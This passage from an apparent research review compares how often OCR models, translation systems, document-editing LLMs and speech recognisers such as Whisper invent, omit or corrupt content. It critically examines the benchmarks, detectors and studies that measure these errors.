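image gain = log p(token | image, prompt) − log p(token | prompt)

Researchers fed the model its own transcript and recorded the probability it gave each token, once with the page and once without. If a token has a probability of 0.9 with the page and 0.3 without it, the gain from seeing the page is the natural logarithm of their ratio, ln 3, or about 1.1. A gain near zero means the model would have been about as likely to write the token without seeing the page, given the text it had already written.

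A model can print a fluent but wrong word either because it barely used the image or because it misread it, and both happened in Greek. For olmOCR, tokens that replaced one Greek word with another had a median gain of 0.17, so the image made them only about 1.2 times more probable. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the median was 1.97, a factor of about seven. Compared with small errors on the same page, such as a wrong accent, word errors depended less on the image in olmOCR and more in Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-2B showed no significant difference.

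The results for Arabic differed again. Word errors had a lower median gain than small errors in all three models, although the researchers only describe this difference and did not test it. They could not measure the gain for the other two VLMs.

Attempts to correct the balance while the model writes point the same way. One method, M3ID, compares the scores with and without the image and subtracts part of the latter:

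adjusted score = (1 + w) × score with image − w × score without image

In these tests the weight w started near zero and grew to at most 0.5. The method approximately reduces the prior's influence in a trained model, so it should help wherever an excessive prior causes the errors. It lowered the median character error rate of the two Qwen models in Greek by 1.06 and 1.73 points, but raised it in Arabic by 7.76 and 2.91. A related method, VCD, subtracts the scores for a noisy copy of the image. It had no significant effect on these models in Greek but improved both in Arabic, by 2.95 and 0.50 points.

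Forbidding characters from other scripts barely changed the error rates of four of the five VLMs in Arabic, but it raised DeepSeek-OCR's by 79 points. In Greek, it raised the error rates of all five by between 12 and 75 points. Finally, Karamolegkou and colleagues had a language model deliberately rewrite the finished transcripts to correct them without seeing the page. This improved the Greek transcripts of four of the seven systems, Tesseract's most of all, but made the Arabic transcripts of six systems worse.

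### Text that nobody can read

In all these tests, the right answer is on the page. When it is not, the correct response is to leave a blank or mark the passage as unclear. *CHURRO* (2025), a study of historical documents, shows a model that did neither with an 18th-century Dutch letter. The model recognised that the page was a letter but could not read it, and wrote "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter").

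Liang and colleagues show the same failure developing by degrees, with fluent invention appearing between accurate copying and obvious collapse. They put increasingly long passages of a story about an old phonograph into a single image, which left DeepSeek-OCR with less visual information for each word. At 2,500 tokens of text, the opening was almost perfect. At 3,000, the opening read "The growth of the Internet has run like a sawmilling machine", which does not appear in the story. At 3,500, the output repeated in a loop, and beyond 8,500 it was only formatting code.

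He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, tested whether models mark text they cannot read. Their benchmark, KIE-HVQA, has 400 questions about identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents in which they blurred or covered parts of the answer. A model should copy clear characters, copy damaged characters that a person could still recognise while noting the damage, and leave a space for characters that nobody could recognise. If dirt hides the "ti" in "beautiful", the right answer has a gap there, even though the word is easy to guess.

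A model's score is the similarity between its answers and the correct ones, measured as one minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. GPT-4o averaged 30.21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the existing models, 35.03%. Much of the difficulty probably lay in sorting characters into classes as instructed, since GPT-4o scored only 22.78% on the *clear* characters, less than on the damaged ones. The low scores therefore do not mean that the models invented the other two thirds. The benchmark includes no traditional OCR system, so it cannot show whether older designs leave more gaps.

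He and colleagues did show that a VLM can learn to leave gaps. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples in which other models reasoned about damaged text. They then used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The score combined the clear characters, the damaged ones and the final answer. The trained model averaged 58.05%, and its results on three sets of ordinary reading questions barely changed. When the researchers rewarded only the clear characters, the model scored 44.15% on the damaged ones instead of 61.34%, so its ability to handle damage depended on rewarding it. The gain over the original model is uncertain because the published results give identical figures for the smallest and largest versions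 of Qwen2.5-VL, and at least one set must be wrong.

Leaving a gap is not always right, however, because a system can use context to recover words that are hard to see. For *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) asked people to film packaging, books and other objects while walking backwards, so that the text shrank from clear to barely legible. They scored systems from 0 to 1 and penalized both missed and invented words. On the sharp opening frames, Google's traditional OCR service scored 0.82, not far below the best. Across all frames, EasyOCR and Tesseract fell to 0.30 and 0.16, while large VLMs such as GPT-6 Astra stayed above 0.7. On such images, an older system avoids inventing words but misses most of the text.

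Before further training, Qwen3-VL-4B inserted 1.83 words for every word on the object. After Tang and Shin trained it on blurred frames, the figure fell to 0.80, and the share of words it read correctly rose from 57% to 70%. The training reduced inventions without increasing omissions, unlike in the Whisper model that Mesolitica had trained on audio without speech. Some of the correct words may have been guesses, since the reference text for each blurred frame came from the sharp version and could include text that was no longer visible.

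### A generative model need not rewrite

Gemini-3-Flash is the most important exception in FaithC4. It has a generative decoder and presumably a very strong language prior, yet it copied scrambled words as well as Tesseract did. Its error rate implies that it misread about 120 of roughly 20,000 scrambled English words, and it restored the original in none of those cases. Ability on clean text does not explain this, because Qwen3.5-4B had the same error rate on unaltered pages but restored the original in 27% of its errors on scrambled words. Either Gemini's encoder passes on enough detail to outweigh the prior, or its training led it to copy. Google has not published enough about the model to tell which.

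Model size does not explain the differences either. Lee and colleagues compared versions of two Qwen families, from 0.8 to 30 billion parameters. In both families, the alterations harmed the 2-billion version least. The worst affected was the smallest version in one family and the 4-billion version in the other, never the largest. This gives little support to the prediction that stronger models alter more. Telling a model to copy typos exactly helped somewhat. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it cut the increase in word error rate caused by scrambling from 2.04 to 1.07 points, but raised the error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

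Specialised generative readers also did well on a practical task. Lee and colleagues tested how well systems could extract ten-character product codes from 150 real documents. The codes have no meaning that a prior could restore. A language model that extracted them from a transcript scored 99.1% when the transcript came from MinerU2.5-Pro, a generative reader, 96.1% when it came from docTR and 86.4% when it came from Tesseract. VLMs that read the codes directly from the page scored from 35.3% to 93.8%, although they had to find the codes as well as read them.

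The clearest evidence that rewriting is not built into the design is that training can reduce it. CHAOS-Bench, a harder test than FaithC4, changes one letter in two or three words on each page of an academic paper and counts how many of those words a system transcribes exactly. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), which introduced the test, reports that the best model it compared kept 14.15% of them. On FaithC4, most systems copied over 90% of altered words. This difference fits the probing result, since a word with one wrong letter stays very close to the original. In *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), training the image encoder to reconstruct its input improved the CHAOS-Bench score by 2.6%, which suggests that part of the loss occurs before the decoder.

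In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B on 14,400 pages, two fifths of which had altered text, using GRPO with a reward for keeping the altered words. A second copy of the model, which was given the correct transcript, suggested the next token whenever the first copy was doing badly. The share of altered words preserved on CHAOS-Bench rose from 4.0% to 59.9%, and the model's score on ordinary documents rose from 80.1 to 91.2. After training, the decoder was still autoregressive and could still draw on its knowledge of English, but it copied most of the altered words.

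## Translation and document editing: whether the shift appears beyond transcription

Translation and document editing also require fidelity to a source, but the source is digital text, so no noise or blur obscures it. If generative systems still invent content, missing evidence cannot be the only cause. Researchers can also compare old and new designs in translation, because both were tested on the same sentences when neural systems began replacing phrase-based ones around 2016.

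### From phrase-based to neural translation

A phrase-based system learns a table of matching phrases from translated texts. It covers the source sentence with phrases from the table and uses a language model to favour natural wording. If it has no match for a word, it usually copies the word unchanged. The neural systems that replaced it were attention encoder-decoders, a design later used for speech in Whisper. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) point out in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* that these systems have no explicit mechanism to make them cover the whole source.

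In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained both types of system on German and English texts from one field at a time, then tested them on other fields. The table shows how the systems translated a film subtitle, "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you").

| Training texts | Phrase-based output | Neural output |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | "Schaue by dich around." | "EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002" |
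| Software | "To Schaue by itself." | "Switches to paused." |
| Koran | "And you see." | "Take heed of your own souls." |
| Law | "In order to implement dich Schaue." | "Sughum gravecorn." |

A reader can tell from the leftover German words that the translation failed, whereas "Take heed of your own souls" looks finished. There are exceptions to this contrast. The phrase-based system trained on the Koran also wrote a fluent but wrong sentence, and the neural system trained on law produced non-words. After training on subtitles, both types translated the sentence correctly.

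Müller and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a neural system and a phrase-based system on medical text and tested both on software, law, the Koran and subtitles. One of the researchers judged 100 sentences per field without knowing which system had translated them. In the unfamiliar fields, 35% of the neural translations were inadequate but at least partly fluent, compared with 4% of the phrase-based ones. For example, the neural system turned "But be subtle about it" into a statement about drug levels in patients with kidney problems. On medical text, the rates were 2% and 1%. The results support the prediction that generative decoders fabricate more than other designs on the same input, although they rest on one person's judgement. BLEU, the usual automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation, did not show the difference, as the two systems averaged 11.7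 and 11.8 in the unfamiliar fields.

Fluent errors also occurred in translations of ordinary news text. Koehn and Knowles compared how two systems with the same BLEU score translated a German sentence about police closing in on someone. The phrase-based system had no translation for the verb and left it in German ("police einkesselte him"), while the neural system produced "police stabbed him".

But neural systems still omitted text as well as inventing it. On the same news text, Koehn and Knowles estimated that the neural system dropped 3,769 of 64,379 source words (5.9%), while the phrase-based system dropped 2,274 (3.5%). In a separate English–Spanish test, neural translations of very long sentences were about 14% too short. These results fit the earlier point that free attention can cause omissions as well as additions.

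Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the word "hallucinations" for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Such output is rare on familiar text, where earlier studies had reported rates of 0.2–2%. To collect enough examples, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, used several automatic detectors to pick 3,415 suspicious translations from about 1.3 million German–English ones. Professional translators found hallucinations in 294 of them: 86 were repetitive, 90 were fluent but only loosely related to the source, and 118 were fluent and unrelated to it.

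In the unrelated group, a sentence about opening the windows of a hotel room to enjoy the view was translated as "The staff were very friendly and helpful", which resembles Whisper's stock phrases. Only 4 of the group's 44 distinct translations were exact copies of training sentences, but the others contained long stretches of text common in the training data.

Guerreiro and colleagues then took 200 flagged translations and generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the network. When they kept the alternative that an automatic quality score ranked highest, the share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell by about two thirds. So in most cases the model could translate the sentence, and a lack of information about the source does not explain its original error. The unrelated translations were the hardest to repair, which fits the idea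 that they come from memorised text.

### Omissions that readers cannot see

These studies looked for failures or provoked them with unfamiliar text. Van Brussel, Tezcan and Macken instead counted every error that commercial systems made when translating 665 ordinary English sentences into Dutch, in *A Fine-grained Error Analysis of NMT, PBMT and RBMT Output*. The sentences came from non-fiction, journalism and company communications. The systems were Google Translate before and after it became neural, and Systran, an older design that translates with hand-written rules. An omission counted as visible if someone reading only the Dutch could tell that something was missing.

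| Type of error | Rule-based (Systran) | Phrase-based (Google, 2014) | Neural (Google, 2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Visible omissions | 40 | 89 | 19 |
| Invisible omissions | 3 | 26 | 43 |
| Words translated as something unrelated | 0 | 9 | 44 |
| All errors | 3,140 | 2,272 | 1,191 |

The neural system made by far the fewest additions, the opposite of what a shift from omission to fabrication would predict. It also omitted less than the phrase-based system, though more than the rule-based one. But it made more errors that a reader of the Dutch alone would miss. Such omissions rose from 26 to 43, even though total omissions fell from 115 to 62. Unrelated words also became more common. For example, a billboard that would "grace the streets of Glasgow" became one that would graze them. Different people annotated the neural and the older output, which may explain some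 of the differences, but hardly a fall in additions from 39 to 2.

Later neural systems still omitted more than they added. In Chinese–English translations from 2021 or earlier, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) attributes 8.6% of the errors to omission and 0.9% to addition. Most audits of AI-written medical notes also report more omissions than additions. When the study weighted errors by severity, the penalty for additions was more than four times as high for human translators as for the machines. Mistranslation was much more common than either, at 42.2%, and invented content can be counted as mistranslation instead of addition, just as it can be counted as substitution in WER.

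### Additions by large language models

Many translation services now use large language models, which add other kinds of text. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) sorts the unsupported text found at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider, into four grades.

| Grade | Unsupported text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Words or symbols repeated many times | "aspetta" (Italian for "wait") over and over |
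| Detached | All or nearly all of the output | An apology for declining to translate a swear word |
| Partially detached | Whole chunks of the output | "Translation into Italian:" before the translation |
| Minimally detached | A couple of words | "North Korea's" added to a sentence about a missile programme |

In the public test data that Vasileva and Sim examined, most of the unsupported text consisted of refusals and comments on the translation, which a reader would recognise at once and not mistake for part of the source. The minimal additions are more serious. In the North Korea example, the English said only "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation named the country, which may be a correct guess but is not in the source. Other translations added that a view of the sea was breathtaking and that a large colour screen was bright.

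About 70% of the older neural hallucinations that Guerreiro and colleagues collected were fluent. This does not fit Vasileva and Sim's description of such hallucinations as mostly repetition and babble, which were easier to detect. Vasileva and Sim also have no matched output from an older system, so they cannot show that minimal additions have become more common.

Text added in translation is hard to catch. One of Vasileva and Sim's detectors matches each word of the translation to words in the source and flags any run of two or more words without a match. On a set of corrections to automatic translations, where the additions were longer, it found 95% of them, and 95% of its warnings were correct. On 197 English–Italian translations, 22 of which had minimal additions, it found 17 of the 22 but also raised 59 false alarms. Vasileva and Sim attribute the five misses to single-word additions.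 Flagging single unmatched words would have caught these, but it produced too many false alarms because good translations often contain words with no direct counterpart in the source. For instance, one Italian translation used three words for "get" in a sentence about children getting toy pieces.

A second detector, which estimates the overall quality of a translation, raised no false alarms on this set but found only 4 of the 22 additions. One extra adjective barely changes the meaning of a whole sentence, so it barely changes the score.

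Some additions are also correct. Human translators often spell out what foreign readers would not know, and the language models did the same when they expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" or wrote "Al's shop" for "Al's". A detector has to distinguish these explanations from inventions that look like them, although only 3 of the 59 false alarms were strictly explanations of this kind. An addition that would improve a translation is still an error in a transcript.

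### Twenty edits to the same document

Translation studies compare designs, but they provide little evidence on whether fabrication grows as generative models improve. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* tests this most directly. Microsoft researchers gave the same documents and instructions to 19 generative models, ranging from weak to very capable. They measured both missing and altered content, whereas many speech studies report only one.

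The researchers collected real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens from 52 fields, including recipes, accounts and crystallography files. Each editing task came with a second instruction that reversed it. In one task, a model split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them again in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers needed no reference answers for the edits. They chained ten round trips, or 20 edits, starting a fresh session for each edit and adding unneeded documents on the same topic. A program written for each field then compared the result with the original. It ignored harmless changes, such as rewriting 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg, but penalised a change from 200 g to 800 g.

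Every model damaged the documents. After 20 edits, the average score was 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, and 10.0% for GPT 5 Nano, the worst.

To divide the damage into deletion and corruption, the researchers counted the elements in each document, such as the ingredients in a recipe, in 38 of the 52 fields:

coverage = min(elements in the result / elements in the original, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

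corruption = coverage − score

If a recipe with ten ingredients comes back with eight and a score of 0.7, deletion is 0.2 and corruption is 0.1. This method produced the earlier deletion shares of 70–73% for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano and 22–27% for the two Claude 4.6 models.

The method can misclassify deletion as corruption. If a model drops two ingredients and invents two others, the count stays the same, so the method classifies all the damage as corruption. The same happens if the model deletes an ingredient's quantity but leaves the ingredient on the list. Corruption also includes many errors other than fabrication, such as incorrect sums, misordered entries, broken file formats and edits that the model never reversed.

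A separate analysis, which labelled individual failures instead of counting elements, found a much smaller difference between models. Deletion made up 35% of failures overall, ranging from 28% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 43% for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Chat. Both results can be right, because counting elements measures how much content a model lost, while labelling failures measures how often something went wrong. A single cut-off file can lose most of a document and still count as one failure. If weak models make a few very large deletions, deletion will cause most of their damage even if it accounts for a minority of their failures. The direction of the shift therefore seems reliable, but its size depends heavily on the method.

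It is also unclear whether a language prior causes most of the corruption. If models were mainly replacing unlikely text with likelier text, documents full of numbers and symbols should be corrupted most, but in single round trips with GPT 5.2, they were corrupted slightly less than natural prose. This is weak evidence, because scores from different fields are only roughly comparable, but it suggests that many of the errors come from failed edits rather than from this kind of replacement.

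Rewriting the whole document might also introduce errors in parts that needed no change. To test this, the researchers gave four GPT models tools for running code and editing files, but the models' final scores fell by about six points on average. Rewriting could still be a cause, because the models often used the tools to write out whole files.

### Shares and totals

Corruption can make up a larger share of a model's damage without increasing in amount, so the claim about stronger models depends on the amounts. Multiplying each model's total damage by its published shares gives only a rough estimate of these amounts, because the totals cover all 52 fields and the shares cover only 38.

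| Model | Total damage after 20 edits | Points lost to deletion | Points lost to corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 Nano | 90.0 | 63–66 | 24–27 |
| GPT 4o | 85.3 | 60–62 | 23–26 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 34.0 | 7–9 | 25–27 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 26.9 | 6–7 | 20–21 |

At these rates, if every error affected a whole entry, GPT 4o would return a 100-entry ledger with about 61 entries missing, 24 wrong and 15 intact. Claude 4.6 Opus would return it with about 7 missing, 20 wrong and 73 intact. The number of wrong entries falls slightly, but their share of all errors rises from 28% to 74% because far fewer entries are missing.

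The amount of corruption understates the improvement, since a model cannot corrupt an entry it has already deleted. About three in five of the 39 entries GPT 4o kept would be wrong, compared with about one in five of the 93 Claude 4.6 Opus kept. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 19.1 points in total, so even if all of that loss were corruption, it would have corrupted slightly less than any model in the table.

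But the share still matters to someone checking the result. A ledger with 61 missing entries is visibly too short, while one with 93 entries looks almost complete, and the checker has to compare it with the original line by line to find the 20 wrong ones.

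## What annotators find in transcripts of real speech

Two large studies checked transcripts of real speech by hand and reached conflicting conclusions. Koenecke and colleagues examined interviews that Whisper transcribed in 2023 and concluded that fabrication was specific to OpenAI. Barański and colleagues found it in all seven recognisers they tested on company earnings calls, including three from NVIDIA. The studies chose their recordings differently and counted different things as fabrication, which accounts for much of the conflict.

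### Whisper on 13,140 interview segments

The first study began with a plot of word error rates. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist on the team, recalls in *How I Teamed Up With Academics To Investigate Transcription Software* (2025) that most of Whisper's results were very good, but a few recordings had error rates above 100% or even 250%. The team wondered whether it had uploaded silent files by mistake. When they checked the audio, they found that Whisper had added whole passages.

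The recordings came from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews in which people with and without aphasia talk about their lives, retell fairy tales and describe pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran each segment through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. A program picked out segments where the two Whisper transcripts differed by several tokens and were both longer than the human transcript. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed fabrications in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total.

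Counting transcripts instead of segments gives a slightly lower rate. The two runs produced 26,280 transcripts, of which 312 (1.2%) contained fabrications, so 125 segments had fabrications in both runs and 62 in only one.

Koenecke and colleagues point out that both figures are probably too low, because the method misses any fabrication that Whisper repeated word for word. Whisper decodes at random only after its first attempt fails its checks, so the method probably catches mostly inventions from passages that failed those checks. A "thank you" that Whisper invented with high confidence would come out the same both times and not be counted. The length rule also excludes inventions shorter than the speech they replace, and the researchers did not count text in the wrong language.

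The method therefore favours long, varied inventions, and many of those it found were disturbing. One speaker described a family in a truck waving and yelling, and Whisper added "That was pretty, extremely barbaric." In another transcript it invented a treatment called "hyperactivated antibiotics". The researchers sorted the 312 transcripts by the harm the text might do. They found violence, sexual content or stereotypes in 19%, made-up names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and false authority, such as thanking viewers or directing them to a website, in 8%. Some transcripts fell into more than one group. The 38% that fell into at least one make up about one in every 220 transcripts Whisper produced.

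### Aphasia and time without speech

Whisper fabricated text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared people of similar age, education and other characteristics (1.8% and 1.2%). Segments from speakers with aphasia averaged 15.5 seconds and 12 words, while the control group's averaged 7.8 seconds and 16 words. If the rates are recalculated using these published averages, the gap is wider per word, but per second of audio the control group has the higher rate.

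| Segments with fabrication | Speakers with aphasia | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 92 of 5,335 | 95 of 7,805 |
| Share of segments | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Per hour of audio | about 4.0 | about 5.6 |
| Per 1,000 words spoken | about 1.4 | about 0.8 |

The fabrication rate per word was nearly twice as high for the aphasia group as for the control group, but an hour of the aphasia group's recordings contained fewer segments with fabrications. The rate per word is probably the most relevant for someone with aphasia who wants a record of what they said.

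Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses caused the fabrications, since the decoder might produce text from background noise. A speech detector found no voice in 41% of the average recording from speakers with aphasia, compared with 15% in the control group. Within each group, however, segments with fabrications had only slightly more time without speech than segments without them: 42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for the control group.

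Pauses were also modestly associated with fabrication in a regression that controlled for age, education and other differences. Raising the share of time without speech from 15% to 41% multiplied the estimated odds of fabrication by about 1.3, while ten extra spoken words multiplied them by about 1.75. In the samples matched by speaker, the share of silence no longer predicted fabrication reliably, although the number of silent seconds did. Longer recordings may simply give Whisper more opportunities to make errors. The experiments with pure noise and silence are much stronger evidence that missing speech can cause fabrication.

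Whisper can also drop speech from people with aphasia. In *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024), a study of Dutch speakers, large-v3 had a word error rate of 38.4% for people with aphasia and 25.0% for others. In its worst transcripts, the model invented long passages and omitted whole stretches of speech that it had wrongly treated as silence. Koenecke and colleagues could not find such omissions because they searched only transcripts longer than the reference.

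### Improvement by December 2023

When the researchers ran the 187 segments again in December 2023, only 12 still produced fabrications, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. They attribute the drop to an update to Whisper in late November. Random variation between runs cannot explain so large a drop, since 125 of the segments had already produced fabrications twice.

Retesting old failures cannot reveal new ones, so the team also reran 250 segments from the full collection, most of them from speakers with aphasia. One transcript contained a new fabrication, a question about why friends would pair people up "to go see Dorothy Maxwell". A single case in 250 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 2%. Whisper had stopped failing on most of the original segments, but the sample was too small to show how far its overall fabrication rate had fallen.

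A system's settings can also affect whether it invents text. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) tested recognisers on recordings of poetry and found that some versions of Whisper kept producing text after the audio had ended. With newer options that use the timing of each word, Whisper added nothing after the end, and its insertion rate of 1.3% matched the average for all the systems tested.

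### Five other companies on Whisper's failures

The researchers also submitted the 187 segments to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable fabrications and wrote that the problem appeared to be specific to OpenAI. In January 2025, Koenecke and colleagues repeated that the findings were specific to Whisper.

This comparison is biased against Whisper because it included only segments on which Whisper had failed, so Whisper's failure rate was 100% by construction. A rival that fabricated just as often, on 1.4% of all segments, but independently of Whisper, would fail on only two or three of the 187 on average and would have about a 7% chance of failing on none. If the test had instead used segments on which the rival had failed, Whisper would have looked almost faultless.

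The test still provides some evidence, because all five companies' services would be very unlikely to produce clean results if they all fabricated as often as Whisper. Recordings that one recogniser transcribes poorly also tend to be hard for others, which makes the clean results more impressive. But the test cannot rule out fabrication at a lower rate, and it provides no evidence about recognisers from other developers.

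These services also had trouble with aphasic speech. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared services from the same five companies and OpenAI on a larger set of AphasiaBank recordings, using transcripts from October 2023. In all six, WER was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia. A service can evidently have trouble with someone's speech without inventing sentences.

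### Seven recognisers on earnings calls

Barański and colleagues took their clips from 119 hours of earnings calls, with English speakers from 27 countries. They ran seven recognisers on all 57,390 segments and measured how much the transcripts disagreed, using each recogniser's output in turn as the reference for the others. They then sent annotators the segments with the most disagreement, which they assumed were the hardest. The annotators excluded clips that had no speech, had people talking over each other or were mainly in another language, which left 3,611.

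Two of the ten paid annotators listened to each clip independently, and a third settled their differences. The annotators judged each transcript against the audio, not the reference transcript, which they often found to be wrong. The first two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Recogniser | Clips with fabrication | Clips with loops | Share of fabrications from its ten commonest phrases |
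|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 1.3% | 53% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 0.5% | 59% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 29.4% | 0.9% | 66% |
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 0.6% | 48% |
| Canary-1B | 33.6% | 0.9% | 44% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 3.1% | 34% |
| Parakeet | 33.7% | 0.2% | 83% |

The last three recognisers come from NVIDIA. Parakeet is a transducer and the other six are attention encoder-decoders. The study included no CTC model or classical pipeline, so it cannot test whether generative decoders fabricate more than older designs.

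Comparing CrisperWhisper with large-v2 is more informative about training. CrisperWhisper is a modified and further trained version of large-v2, and it fabricated text in about half as many clips as large-v2. The gap between these two closely related encoder-decoders is larger than the gap between Parakeet and any of the other six.

Ten phrases made up 83% of Parakeet's fabrications, compared with 55% for the average recogniser, and loops were rarer than in any other system. This fits the theory that a transducer can insert fluent words but is less likely to keep adding them.

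Most of the common phrases were one or two words long. The most frequent across the seven systems included "you", "thank you", "okay", "good" and "yeah". "Question" and "ahead" also appeared on every recogniser's list, presumably because moderators of earnings calls often invite the next question and tell people to go ahead. "Thank you" is also one of the phrases Whisper typically produces during silence, but the overlap does not prove a common cause, since people often say it on these calls.

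Some of these errors are minor. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of automatic detector on the outputs of large-v3. All three missed the same 12% of the fabrications, almost all of which were single function words, such as "was" or "The".

Barański and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to grade every fabrication as minor, moderate or severe. It graded as severe more than a quarter of those from Parakeet, CrisperWhisper and large-v3, and more than 38% of those from large-v2 and the two Canary models. Combining these shares with the rates in the table suggests that Parakeet made a severe fabrication in at least 8% of the clips, and large-v3 in about 6% or more. So the broad definition inflates the totals, but it does not explain all the fabrications from other designs. However, the researchers checked only that GPT-4o mini graded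 consistently, not that people agreed with its grades.

### Why the earnings-call rates are so high

The 3,611 clips are about 6% of the collection, and Barański and colleagues warn that their rates do not reflect normal use. A long invention by any one recogniser increases the measured disagreement, which makes the clip more likely to be included. The selection therefore favours difficult audio and, to some extent, fabrications themselves.

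Very short clips also contributed to the fabrication rate. One part of the dataset, reserved for testing detectors, includes only clips longer than a second with at least three words. Its average fabrication rate was 22.6%, compared with 33.6% in the rest of the dataset.

The choice of recognisers may also have affected the ranking. Seven systems form 21 pairs, and four of the seven belong to the Whisper family. If all four fail in the same way on a clip while the NVIDIA models get it right, 12 pairs disagree, compared with six if only Parakeet fails. The selection is therefore more sensitive to errors that the Whisper models share, and small differences in the table are weak evidence of which recogniser is more reliable.

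The dataset gives a minimum rate for the whole collection. Annotators marked 858 outputs from large-v3 as containing invented text, so even if the model invented nothing in the other segments, its rate over all 57,390 would be 1.5%. That is close to the 1.4% from the AphasiaBank interviews, but the match is a coincidence, because one figure includes stray single words and the other mostly reflects long additions.

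### Is the problem specific to OpenAI?

NVIDIA's models also fabricate text, so the broad claim that only OpenAI's recognisers do so is false. The results do not contradict the narrower finding about the five other companies, because Barański and colleagues tested none of those companies' services. Whisper is the only system in both studies.

*Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer comparison between Whisper and commercial services. The researchers ran ten systems on the same 200 dictations, which they had not selected for any system's failures. Manual review found fabrications in 57 transcripts from Whisper large-v2, one from the dental product DigitalTCO, and none from the other eight systems. Some of the text Whisper invented thanked viewers for watching, and some described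 fillings or missing teeth that the speaker had not mentioned.

Whisper therefore seems to have been unusually prone to inventing phrases and sentences. But GPT-4o Transcribe, also from OpenAI, was one of the eight systems that invented none, so the problem does not affect all of the company's systems. The dictations were prepared texts read aloud, and the same systems might do worse on conversation.

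Recognisers built on large language models have the problem too. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) studied Qwen2-Audio and Mistral's Voxtral in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*. They labelled 1,950 transcripts of English and German parliamentary speech by hand and found fabrications in 142, or 7.3%. Overall, the evidence suggests that models of several designs and from several developers fabricate text, but that the frequency and form of the fabrications vary greatly between models.

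### Estimating how often it happens

Some of the variation between studies comes from the length of the transcripts. Whisper fabricated text in 28.5% of the dictations in the dental study and 1.4% of the interview segments from AphasiaBank, a twentyfold difference. But each dictation contained about 217 words, compared with about 14 in a segment. The gap is much smaller per 1,000 words, at about 1.3 dictations and 1.0 segments with a fabrication.

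The rate of fabrication depends on the type of audio, even when the model and the method stay the same. To label more recordings than they could check by hand, Waldendorf and colleagues used a rule that flagged transcripts differing greatly from the reference in wording and meaning. It flagged 1.1% of transcripts of English parliamentary speech for both models, but 15.8% of phone-call transcripts for Voxtral and 20.6% for Qwen2-Audio. On the hand-labelled transcripts, almost everything the rule flagged was a real fabrication, but it found only 44% of the fabrications, so the true rate for parliamentary speech is probably more than twice the flagged rate. Some of the flagged phone-call transcripts may be badly misheard speech rather than fabrications, since both models made many more errors of every kind on phone calls.

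A small check can also miss rare errors. *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (2024) used a small version of Whisper to transcribe more than 650,000 hours of podcasts. The researchers reviewed just over 100 segments by hand and found one fabrication, at the end of a recording. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as 5%. They also discarded about 11% of episodes because one repeated phrase made up too much of the transcript, so the finished collection understates how often Whisper went wrong.

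None of these samples represents the audio that people normally transcribe. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, researchers would need a random sample of users' recordings, listeners who check every transcript, not just suspicious ones, and a definition that separates a stray "okay" from an invented sentence.

### Judging cause and harm by ear

Careful listeners can establish that the words do not match the sound, but they cannot tell whether a decoder wrote "thank you" because it relied on its language prior, learned a false pairing from video captions, or transcribed a cough as speech. Their judgement is also less reliable when the speech is unclear. The arbiter in the earnings-call study marked 14% of the examples as inaudible, and in those cases nobody can be certain that a word has no counterpart in the audio.

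Harm is even harder to judge from a transcript. Koenecke and colleagues classified the harm that invented text could cause if someone relied on it, but did not study what happened when people read the transcripts. Their scheme counts "Thank you for watching!" as harmful because it misrepresents who is speaking, although most readers would recognise it as a mistake, but does not count the invented recipe about softened butter, which a reader has less reason to doubt.

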